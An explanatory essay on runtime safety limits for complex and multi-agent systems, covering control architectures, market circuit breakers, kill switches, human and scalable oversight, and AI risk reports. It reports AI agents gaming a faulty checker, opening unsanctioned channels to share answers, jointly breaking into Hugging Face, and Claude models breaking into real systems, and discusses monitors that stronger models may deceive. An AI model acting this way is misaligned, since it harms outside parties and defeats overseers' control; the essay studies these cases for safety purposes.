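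The case study can't separate these causes because the researchers did not vary them one at a time. The behaviour did recur in independent runs, according to The Next Web. One of the objectors also guessed that the exercise was an alignment test, and agents that suspect they are being tested may behave better than they otherwise would.

According to The Next Web, the researchers don't think repairing the checker would be enough, since agents could keep looking for new flaws. They recommend giving agents ways to settle disputes and a scale of penalties. Vaid's simpler advice is to label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. This would have slowed the spread in both studies if the hidden tests didn't share the flaw. Someone would also have to read the objectors' reports while the system was running.

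Stopping agents from communicating may make errors harder to find. In DeepMind's swarm, the objectors found the false proofs because the library was open to everyone. A ban may also fail, because agents can create channels that nobody planned. Clark describes an incident in June 2026 in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki and used them to share answers. They were supposed to read from the internet but not write to it. Any safety argument that lists the ways agents can affect one another may therefore be incomplete.

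### When does a group count as an agent?

A group can also do better than its members. In *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), the philosopher Christian List describes a study of multiple-choice exams from the 1990s. An imaginary student who gave the class's most common answer for each question scored much higher than the real students' average. Condorcet's jury theorem explains why. If each of 11 people has a 60 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority has about a 75 percent chance, and the figure approaches 100 percent as the group grows. This holds only if their errors are independent, which is unlikely among agents that copy from one another.

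The imaginary student is good at exams but isn't an agent. According to List, a group is an agent only if it represents its surroundings, has goals, and can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals. Companies and states can meet all three conditions, but a crowd moving through a square does not, even if its flow has emergent properties.

The distinction matters for responsibility. Sometimes a company causes harm that nobody can trace to any one employee or director, and courts can still hold the company liable and make it pay. List sees a similar gap in responsibility when AI systems cause harm, but asks how anyone could punish an AI system, since there is no obvious equivalent to taking away a company's assets.

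The relays that brought down the Iberian grid did not form a group agent by List's conditions. Each responded to its own measurement, and the collapse served no shared goal. Vaid's networks were also closer to a crowd than to a group agent. Individual agents had goals and could act, but each saw only six neighbours, and nothing in the network represented the whole situation.

DeepMind's swarm is a harder case. Its library and message board formed a kind of shared representation, and all the agents had the same task. But they competed for credit, disagreed about whether to cheat, and had no procedure, such as a company's board vote, for settling on a common aim. It seems best to regard the swarm as many agents in one badly designed institution.

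The strongest candidate for a case of AI agents acting as a single agent is an incident in July 2026, when a group of agents organised themselves and attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. The attack shows that the group could act and suggests that its members shared a picture of the target. It is less certain that the group had a goal of its own, because agents that each pursue the same assigned task can coordinate without forming any further aim together.

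## What limits can be enforced while the system runs?

Tests of single parts can miss behaviour that arises only when the parts interact, so engineers also monitor the whole system while it runs. They let it act freely inside an operating envelope, the set of conditions in which they don't need to intervene, and add a second mechanism that corrects it at the edge. This doesn't require engineers to predict everything the system will do, but they do have to define the edge, measure how close the system is to it, and supply a correction that works in time.

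### How does the observer/controller architecture work?

Organic computing, the German programme for machines that organise themselves, needed a way to correct the unwanted results of the freedom it gave them. Richter and colleagues proposed an observer/controller architecture for this in 2006, and Richter (2009), in *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems*, sets it out in detail. It adds a feedback loop to a system that can already run by itself:

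1. The components organise themselves by their own local rules. They carry on if the observer and controller fail, though less well.
2. The observer collects data about the components, such as their positions, and works out further quantities, such as their speeds.
3. It condenses the data into a few numbers that describe the whole system, and may predict how they will change.
4. The controller compares these numbers with the goals that people have set. While the numbers stay in range, it does nothing.
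5. If a number leaves its range, the controller picks the action with the best record in similar situations. It can change the components' local rules, their number, the connections between them, or their surroundings.
6. It waits for the action to take effect, measures the result and updates the record. Without the wait, it might correct the same deviation twice.

The controller can also try out new actions in a simulation first, because trial and error on the real system could damage it.

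The third step requires a number for an emergent pattern, and Richter uses entropy. Suppose 40 delivery robots work in four districts, and p is the share of them in a given district. The entropy H is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the districts. It reaches its maximum of 2 bits when there are ten robots in each. Richter's relative emergence measures how far the entropy has fallen below that maximum:

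e = (H_max − H) / H_max

The value of e is 0 when the robots are spread evenly and 1 when all 40 are in one district. With 28 robots in one district and four in each of the others, H is about 1.36 bits and e is 0.32. If the company has set a limit of 0.3, the controller intervenes, for example by making the crowded district less attractive in the robots' trading rule.

The value would be 0.32 whether the 28 robots were serving customers near a stadium or stuck outside the depot. Richter also points out that the result depends on which attribute the observer measures. Robots spread evenly over the city may all have nearly empty batteries. The architecture can therefore catch a known kind of trouble even when its cause is unknown, but it will probably miss a kind that nobody thought to measure.

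Hoffmann, Nafz and colleagues apply the idea to factory robots in *Developing Self-Organizing Robotic Cells using Organic Computing Principles*, where they call the envelope a "corridor" of expected behaviour. Developers write the corridor as a set of constraints on how the robots may divide up the work. If a broken drill causes a constraint to be violated, the robot first tries to solve the problem alone, perhaps with a spare drill. If it can't, it works with its neighbours to find a new division of labour. A factory can usually tolerate the system leaving the corridor until the problem is solved, but in a vehicle, leaving it even briefly could cause a collision that can't be undone.

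### What did it achieve at traffic lights?

In *Organic Traffic Control*, Prothmann (2011) built an observer/controller for traffic lights and tested it in simulations of two real junctions in Hamburg. Engineers usually prepare signal plans for typical days, and these plans work poorly on unusual ones. For example, traffic on a main road in Karlsruhe dropped sharply one Sunday in June 2010 while Germany played England at the World Cup.

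Prothmann's observer estimates the traffic flow in each stream and the average delay per vehicle. Every two cycles of the lights, the controller looks for a stored signal plan that suits the current flows. If it finds none, it uses a plan for similar traffic while an evolutionary algorithm searches for a better one by varying existing plans and keeping the best.

The controller can change only the length of the cycle and of each green phase. It can't shorten a phase below a set minimum, and it can't alter the order of the phases or the transitions between them, which give vehicles time to clear the junction. A poor choice can therefore cause a long queue, but it can't give conflicting streams of traffic a green light at the same time.

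At the smaller junction, the average delay over a 13-hour day was 13.7 percent lower than with the existing plans, although the controller began with no stored plans. By the third day the reduction was 14.9 percent. At the larger junction it was about 20 percent, but delays there were slightly longer than before at the start of the morning peak. This was because the observer averaged the flow over the last ten cycles, which is 15 minutes if a cycle lasts 90 seconds, and the average lagged behind the rapidly growing traffic.

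Some of the gain may come from better information, because Prothmann assumed that the junctions had extra detectors. Like much work in the field at the time, the study did not test the controller on a street. In *Special Issue on Organic Computing*, Würtz, Bellman and colleagues (2010) noted that every paper in their collection relied on computer simulations. They also called the methods "still in their infancy".

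### Can a simple controller guard a complex one?

At the traffic lights, fixed rules kept traffic safe and the learning controller only improved the flow. Runtime assurance divides the work in the same way for systems that can get into danger by themselves. A simple, trusted mechanism monitors a complex controller and overrides it when the system reaches the limit of its safe operating range.

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the widely used Simplex architecture. It has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers can verify, and a switch between them. The switch must act while the simple controller can still recover. A car travelling towards a wall at 50 kilometres an hour hasn't crashed when it is half a metre away, but no brakes could stop it in time.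 Engineers therefore calculate the set of states from which the simple controller can always return to safety. At each check, the switch must determine whether the system will still be in that set at the next check, whatever the complex controller does before then.

The US Air Force began installing a system of this kind in its F-16 fighters in 2014, with the pilot as the complex controller. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. Just before it would be too late to avoid the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a steep climb. It has saved more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. It is designed to wait until the last moment because pilots often fly low and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

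With Simplex, engineers need to verify only the switch and the simple controller. They can replace the complex controller, or let it learn, without redoing the safety argument. This avoids one of the main problems with testing, which is that the evidence loses much of its value whenever the software changes.

### How does a control barrier function keep a distance?

A control barrier function restricts the complex controller gradually, changing its commands only as far as safety requires, whereas a switch takes over completely and often abruptly. Aaron Ames and colleagues developed the modern version of the control barrier function in the 2010s.

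Engineers first choose a function h of the system's state x that is negative in unsafe states. The safe set consists of all states with h(x) ≥ 0. The controller may then give any command for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. While h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it must fall ever more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the system starts in the safe set and always obeys this condition, h never drops below h(0) × e^(−αt), which is never negative, so the system stays in the safe set.

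Suppose a delivery robot approaches a parked van and must stay at least two metres away. If d is the distance in metres, then h = d − 2. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed v, so dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 2). The table uses α = 0.5 per second.

| Distance to van | h | Highest permitted speed | Braking at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8 m | 4 m/s | 2 m/s² |
| 6 m | 4 m | 2 m/s | 1 m/s² |
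| 4 m | 2 m | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s² |

If the route planner outputs a speed of 3 metres per second, the robot drives at that speed until it is eight metres from the van and then slows down. A larger α would let it approach faster and brake later. But with α = 2, the robot could be travelling at 16 metres per second when it is ten metres from the van, and would then have to brake at more than three times the acceleration of gravity.

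A better choice of h includes the stopping distance. If the brakes can deliver b = 2 m/s², a robot at speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so the engineers set h = d − 2 − v²/(2b). The condition now limits the robot's acceleration a:

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

At a distance of 10 metres and a speed of 4 m/s, the robot's stopping distance is 4 metres and h is 4. With α = 0.5, it must brake at 1 m/s² or more. At the edge of the safe set, where h is zero, the required braking rises to 2 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver.

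### What does the guarantee depend on?

The proof assumes that the van stays parked. If it reverses at 1 metre per second, the gap closes at v + 1, and the first version of the condition becomes v ≤ 0.5(d − 2) − 1. The robot must now stand still at four metres and back away at any shorter distance. If something behind the robot blocks its way, it cannot preserve the gap.

Sensors and brakes also have to work as assumed. If the sensor reads half a metre too long, the robot stops 1.5 metres from the van. Engineers can allow for that with a larger margin, but no margin helps if the sensor doesn't detect the van. Wet leaves could halve the braking to 1 m/s². A robot that waited until the edge of the safe set to brake, six metres from the van and moving at 4 metres per second, would then hit it at 2 metres per second.

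Lastly, the fallback must itself be safe. Standing still two metres from a van is usually safe. But if two robots meet on a narrow pavement, both may stop to keep their distance and block the way for everyone, even though each is in its safe set.

### What happened in the Flash Crash?

Stock exchanges enforce limits on share prices, which no single machine controls because they emerge from the orders of thousands of people and trading programs. In the Flash Crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the events in a report that September.

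At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts. These firms hold only small positions, so they soon resold them, often to one another. Their trades increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

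If each contract that the program sold changed hands six times within a minute, the program would sell another 6 × 0.09 = 0.54 contracts in its next round. By the formula for cascades, this feedback would roughly double total sales. The loop would run away by itself only if each contract changed hands more than 11 times a minute. Buyers also withdrew as prices fell, and the loop probably could not have run away without that. In 14 seconds just before 2:45:28, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

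At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange detected that waiting orders could set off a further cascade and paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so the recovery didn't depend on stopping it. The pause seems to have given buyers time to return, but we can't tell from one event whether the price would have recovered anyway.

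Individual shares had no such pause, and many fell furthest after the futures had begun to recover. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent or less, and the exchanges later cancelled them. According to Compliance Week, regulators asked in their preliminary report whether it had made matters worse that some exchanges slowed trading in a share while others carried on. They also raised questions about "stub quotes", absurdly high or low prices that firms post only to meet a formal duty to quote. ForexLive (2010) reports that the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities ran 5 to 20 seconds late, or more, for over five minutes, so a trading program that relied on them would have been using outdated prices.

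Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues later examined the individual trades in the futures contract on that day and the three days before. They found that the high-frequency firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell, so a check for programs that had started to misbehave would not have found one among them. Investigators later found that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had placed large orders intending to cancel them. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders contributed to the fall is still disputed.

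### Do price bands and circuit breakers help?

US exchanges began to introduce price bands for individual shares in 2013. For most of the day, the band for most large companies extends 5 percent above and below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes on every exchange. A separate circuit breaker pauses trading across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent, except late in the day. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

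The market-wide breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. An industry working group concluded that the pauses had calmed the market, but it had no similar market without pauses for comparison. The bands performed less well on 24 August 2015, when they caused nearly 1,300 pauses. Many of these pauses affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. They couldn't do so reliably while trading in the fund or some of its shares was paused, so pauses that protected some prices made others less accurate.

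In a 1997 study of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, Kenneth Kim and Ghon Rhee tried to make a fairer comparison, between shares that had hit their daily price limit and shares that had nearly hit it. Those that hit the limit remained more volatile over the following days, which suggests that the limit had postponed some of the movement. But they may also have differed in other ways, such as having had more dramatic news.

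Investors who expect a trading halt may hurry to sell before it begins, which pushes prices towards the limit that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 percent and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7 percent. On 7 January, the market reached the 7 percent limit within minutes of trading resuming after the pause, and closed less than half an hour after it had opened. The authorities suspended the scheme after four days of trading. Prices were already falling for other reasons, but the narrow gap between the limits gave investors a strong reason to sell quickly.

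This problem arises when the parts of a system can anticipate the limit and gain by acting first. It doesn't arise with the delivery robot, because a parked van doesn't react to the value of h. The five-second pause of 2010 gave traders little reason to rush, since few would lose much by waiting that long. Losing access to their money until the next day is far more serious.

### Can AI agents have an operating envelope?

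Some limits on AI agents work much like a barrier. If a purchasing agent has a budget of €1,000, a payment system can refuse any payment that would take the remaining money below zero. The same method works for the number of emails an agent may send or the computing power it may use.

Limits enforced while a system runs have to apply to totals. OpenAI observes that many safety controls for AI assistants are designed around individual actions. These controls block forbidden actions and prompt the user about sensitive ones. An agent that needs approval only for payments above €100 could make 50 payments of €90 and spend €4,500 without any approval. Actions that are harmless on their own can also be harmful in combination, such as reading a confidential file and then writing to somebody outside the company.

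Software can prevent that combination if it tracks where data came from. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL, a system that labels each piece of data an agent handles and checks the labels before every action. It completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test of agents, compared with 84 percent for an agent without this protection. The system can guarantee that certain data never reach certain people, but it can't check whether the messages it lets through are true.

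When a harm, such as a misleading answer, cannot be written as a formula, developers use another AI model as the monitor. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a weaker model they trusted and a stronger one they did not. The stronger model wrote programs that might contain deliberate flaws, and the weaker one picked out the most suspicious for closer inspection. The arrangement resembles Simplex, but the decision to intervene now depends on the monitor's estimate, which can be wrong, and the stronger model may try to deceive the monitor. False alarms also take time to check. If an AI system performs a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, people have 1,000 false alarms to check, which takes nearly 17 hours at a minute each.

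An observer could also look for patterns across a whole group of agents, as Richter's does. As cheating spread through Vaid's networks, more and more agents submitted code that exploited the same faulty test. Measuring how varied their solutions were might have revealed this before anybody identified the cheat. But variety would also fall when many agents independently found the correct answer, so the measure could only indicate where people should look.

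### When is stopping unsafe or too late?

If an agent's behaviour has no clear boundary, the simplest fallback is to switch it off. In August 2026, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

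That is fast compared with most human decisions, though a system that performs a million actions a day would carry out about 400 more in that time. It would have been too slow for the Iberian blackout, in which 24 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the loss of the last alternating-current lines to France. In cascades that fast, software has to give the order automatically, as it did in the Flash Crash.

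The 35 seconds also start only when somebody gives the order. A faster switch would have made almost no difference in Google DeepMind's swarm of mathematical agents, because false proofs accumulated for 27 minutes while the objectors' reports went unread.

Stopping a model's output doesn't undo what it has already done. Emails stay sent, and programs that an agent started on other computers may keep running. A halt can also leave a job half finished, with money taken from one account and not yet paid into another. Databases avoid this by treating the two steps as one transaction, so that either both take effect or neither does. Agents that work across several companies' systems often have no such protection.

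Going back to an earlier version can be dangerous as well. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because it had failed to install new software on one of eight servers, and an obsolete program on that server began to send orders. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, but the obsolete program then ran on all eight.

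Some physical systems have no safe way to stop at once. A nuclear reactor still produces about 6 percent of its normal heat just after the chain reaction ends. The three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but they melted down after the tsunami cut power to their cooling systems. An aircraft in flight needs a controller until it lands. A driverless car can usually stop, but it may block an ambulance if it stops in the wrong place.

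For that reason, designers often program a driverless car to pull over instead of stopping where it is. In October 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car hit her too and stopped. Its software failed to detect that she was underneath, and the car pulled over, dragging her about six metres to the side of the road.

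## Should safety rest on human control or on the system's own aims?

A payment cap or a minimum distance works as a safety limit because engineers can define it and a machine can measure it. Nobody can yet define and measure an honest answer or a fair decision this way, so safety in those cases has to rest on something else, and researchers disagree about what.

Some proposals would keep people able to understand and override AI systems. Others would give the systems good aims, because nobody will be watching most of their work. Another proposal is to limit how independent or numerous AI systems become. Chin and colleagues would protect people's ability to set and reach goals, even if nobody directs each AI system. Developers can combine these approaches, but each depends on different evidence.

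### Can people keep the power to override?

The case for human oversight is partly about errors and partly about responsibility. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the idea of "meaningful human control" to debates about autonomous weapons, where a campaign group introduced the phrase in 2013. Under such control, people can understand a system's important decisions, intervene in them and answer for them. If diagnostic software misses a tumour, a doctor who could have overruled it can be asked to explain, but if nobody had that power, the patient may have nobody to hold responsible.

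Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns this idea into a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications. Companies must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
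- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

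The main objection is that people can't oversee agents in the way Article 14 requires. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems that are meant to work largely without people, and point out that many agents don't count as high-risk. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Within a month it had lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving employees steep discounts when they asked. A later version, with a second AI agent as its "CEO", did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A stop button would have been little help with the discounts, because no single discount looked like an emergency.

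Defenders of oversight can reply that Article 14 requires measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and setting, not a person's approval of every action. Liu and Xu, who accept that modern systems act faster than people can react, propose three levels of oversight. An AI system may decide routine matters alone and make moderately risky decisions under supervision, while people make the final decision on anything dangerous. This saves people a lot of attention, but somebody has to assign each task to the right level, and a task can change while the agent is working on it. An agent that starts by tidying a mailbox may end up answering a letter about a contract.

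### Can AI help people judge AI?

Scalable oversight is a family of methods in which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, usually with AI assistance. These methods apply Stafford Beer's idea of amplification to judgement and rely on work being easier to judge than to do.

In debate, one such method, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent.

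The harder problem is what happens as the systems under supervision become more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat oversight. They rated the players with Elo scores, which chess organisations use to predict results. If the Guard's rating is E_G and Houdini's is E_H, the chance that the Guard wins is:

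1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A player has a 50 percent chance of beating an opponent with the same rating, and about a 9 percent chance of beating one rated 400 points higher. Each model has one rating as a Guard and another as Houdini, plus a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Engels and colleagues expected skill at a game to rise with general ability only within a certain range. Below that range a model can't play at all, and above it the model has nothing left to learn, as with noughts and crosses.

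They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest system were 400 general points above the first trusted overseer. The estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
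| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story told by a third model | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap grows. Debate looks best at 51.7 percent, but that is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picked at random would be right half the time.

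Nesting helps by making each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps worked 90 percent of the time, all four would succeed only about 66 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues also consider a case where developers repeat the process for each new generation of AI and a single failure means a permanent loss of control. With a 5 percent chance of failure each time and one new generation a year, the chance of still being in control drops to half after about 13.5 years. With two generations a year, it drops to half in less than seven years.

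These figures are rough. Engels and colleagues told the models to play the villain, and a model with bad aims of its own may behave differently. Their games are also much simpler than real work. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers won only slightly more than half their games against the weakest Guards, so the 10 percent estimate seems to depend on extending the trend to stronger systems. More capable attackers won more often because more of their flaws worked, but they were no better at hiding a working flaw.

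The games differed in which side gained more from greater ability. In Debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more than Guards. Developers can therefore choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer, and this choice may matter more than the size of the ability gap.

AI already helps people with reviews too large to do by hand. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A first scan found signs of internet access in 9.2 million of roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, a person would have needed about 85 working years to review them.

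The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. That is a weak test of its reliability, since a method that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because its AI-run selection left out some transcripts of runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator.

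### Would good aims be safer?

People will check only part of what AI systems do. If reviewers look at 1,000 of the million actions that a system performs each day, the safety of the other 999,000 depends on how the system behaves without review. This is the main argument for giving it good aims. A system that aims to avoid harm might do so even in situations that no rule covers.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) say in *Positive Alignment* that most research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, has concentrated on preventing harm. A system can obey a long list of prohibitions and still flatter its users or distract them. Each new prohibition deals with one problem, often after the problem has hurt somebody. They would add the positive aim of helping people and communities flourish, and they expect a system that pursues it to avoid many of these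 faults without a separate rule for each.

The main objection to relying on a system's own aims is that nobody can reliably tell what they are. An agent that is honest only when it thinks someone is watching behaves identically to an honest agent in every test it recognises. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's aims or taught it to do well on the tests.

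The break-ins during Anthropic's security testing show how a model can do harm without any hostile aim. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Winning a security exercise is a reasonable aim, but the models gave it too much weight compared with the harm to people outside the exercise.

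People also disagree about which aims are good. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system built to improve people's lives could become paternalistic and push its users towards values they never chose. They propose letting users and communities decide what the system should help them with. This protects a user who wants help to drink less, but it doesn't settle what the system should do when one user's goal harms someone else.

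Supporters can reply that aims don't have to be perfect or fully known to be useful, because they make oversight work better. Suppose people inspect 1 percent of a system's actions at random. If the system makes 500 serious mistakes a year without trying to hide them, the chance of finding at least one is better than 99 percent. If it misbehaves only where it knows that nobody will look, the inspectors find none. Good aims also helped in the experiments on cheating in groups of agents, where one model reported the faulty test even after its teammates had cheated. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that good aims can replace oversight.

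### How much do people know about a closely studied model?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that the company previously rated this risk "very low".

Anthropic's safety argument depends on both its models' aims and human control, but more on aims. The company thinks its models are very unlikely to have seriously bad aims that affect all their behaviour and have gone unnoticed. If they did, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

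Anthropic supports that claim with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately used adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. Each kind leads it to conclude "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and its overall conclusion is "very unlikely". Several moderately good pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case only if they don't share a weakness. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests and behave better in them.

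METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

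METR described the review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing from the company.

If METR is right, the safety of these models rested mainly on what they couldn't do, and much less on human control or good aims. This protection is real, but it weakens with each more capable model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, used much more non-public data to examine a different risk, that AI could speed up its own development. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A model that can do research can't necessarily cause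 a catastrophe unnoticed, but the finding suggests that people shouldn't count on limited capabilities for long.

### Does logic show that nobody can control advanced AI?

For some writers, better evidence wouldn't solve the problem. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI even in principle. The argument concerns the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how a driverless car might respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!":

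- **Explicit:** it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- **Implicit:** it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
- **Aligned:** it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- **Delegated:** it doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good.

The argument then has four steps:

1. Explicit control can't be complete. If somebody gives the order "Disobey!", a machine that obeys it has disobeyed, and a machine that disobeys it has also failed to follow an order.
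2. Delegated control is no control at all. It isn't safe either, because the machine might serve the values of some improved humanity and not those of people alive today.
3. Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes. They exchange some control for some safety, or the reverse, and guarantee neither.
4. Results from other fields point the same way. For example, anyone who could predict every decision of a superintelligence would have to be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

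Yampolskiy concludes that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones.

Yampolskiy's argument doesn't succeed as a proof. The order "Disobey!" shows only that no machine can carry out every possible order. A car that replies "I can't follow that order" and keeps to its route endangers nobody. Safety also doesn't require predicting every decision. A beginner can't predict a chess program's next move, but can be sure that it won't move a pawn backwards. Undecidability, which Yampolskiy also cites, rules out a general method of checking all programs, but not a proof about a particular one.

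The argument is stronger as a warning. Making a system follow orders conflicts with letting it use better judgement than the person who gives them. Yampolskiy is also right that nobody has shown how a less intelligent agent could stay in control of a more intelligent one indefinitely. Babies, for example, get good care from far more capable parents without controlling them.

The warning applies to relying on good aims as well as on oversight. Yampolskiy argues that human values conflict and change over time, so no single set of aims would suit everybody. He also argues that a system with suitable aims might not keep them. The paper recommends looking at collections of powerful but narrow AI services, which are easier to control individually, and considering limited moratoriums and partial bans.

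However, the impossibility argument alone doesn't justify restriction. Yampolskiy holds that where extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Restriction fails by that standard too, because nobody can be certain that every company and government will obey a ban. He also quotes an argument that someone could strip the safeguards from a safe AI system and distribute the result. His paper ends by saying that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, which is hard to reconcile with denying partial safety. If an imperfect ban is worth having, then so are imperfect oversight and imperfectly good aims. The impossibility argument therefore doesn't favour restriction, oversight or good aims over the others. But the lack of evidence about how to oversee much more capable systems is a reason to delay building them.

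### Should people restrict autonomy or numbers?

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed restricting autonomy by building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part would produce theories to account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would attach probabilities to their results. The design is attractive because a system with no goals to pursue has no reason to deceive people or resist correction.

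Critics can object that people want AI systems to get things done, and that somebody could easily turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out each answer. Bengio and colleagues think their system would still be useful in a world with agents, because it could estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause serious harm and block the action if the estimate were too high. The threshold would have to be very strict, since an agent that performs a million actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk, could still cause about one serious harm every day. The guard would be only as good as its estimates, but it wouldn't need to share the agent's aims.

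In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) proposes limiting the number of agents and outlawing large swarms. Davenport thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. The main example is the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test with 1,200 OpenAI agents. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the break-in. A group of 1,200 agents contains more than 700,000 pairs that might influence each other.

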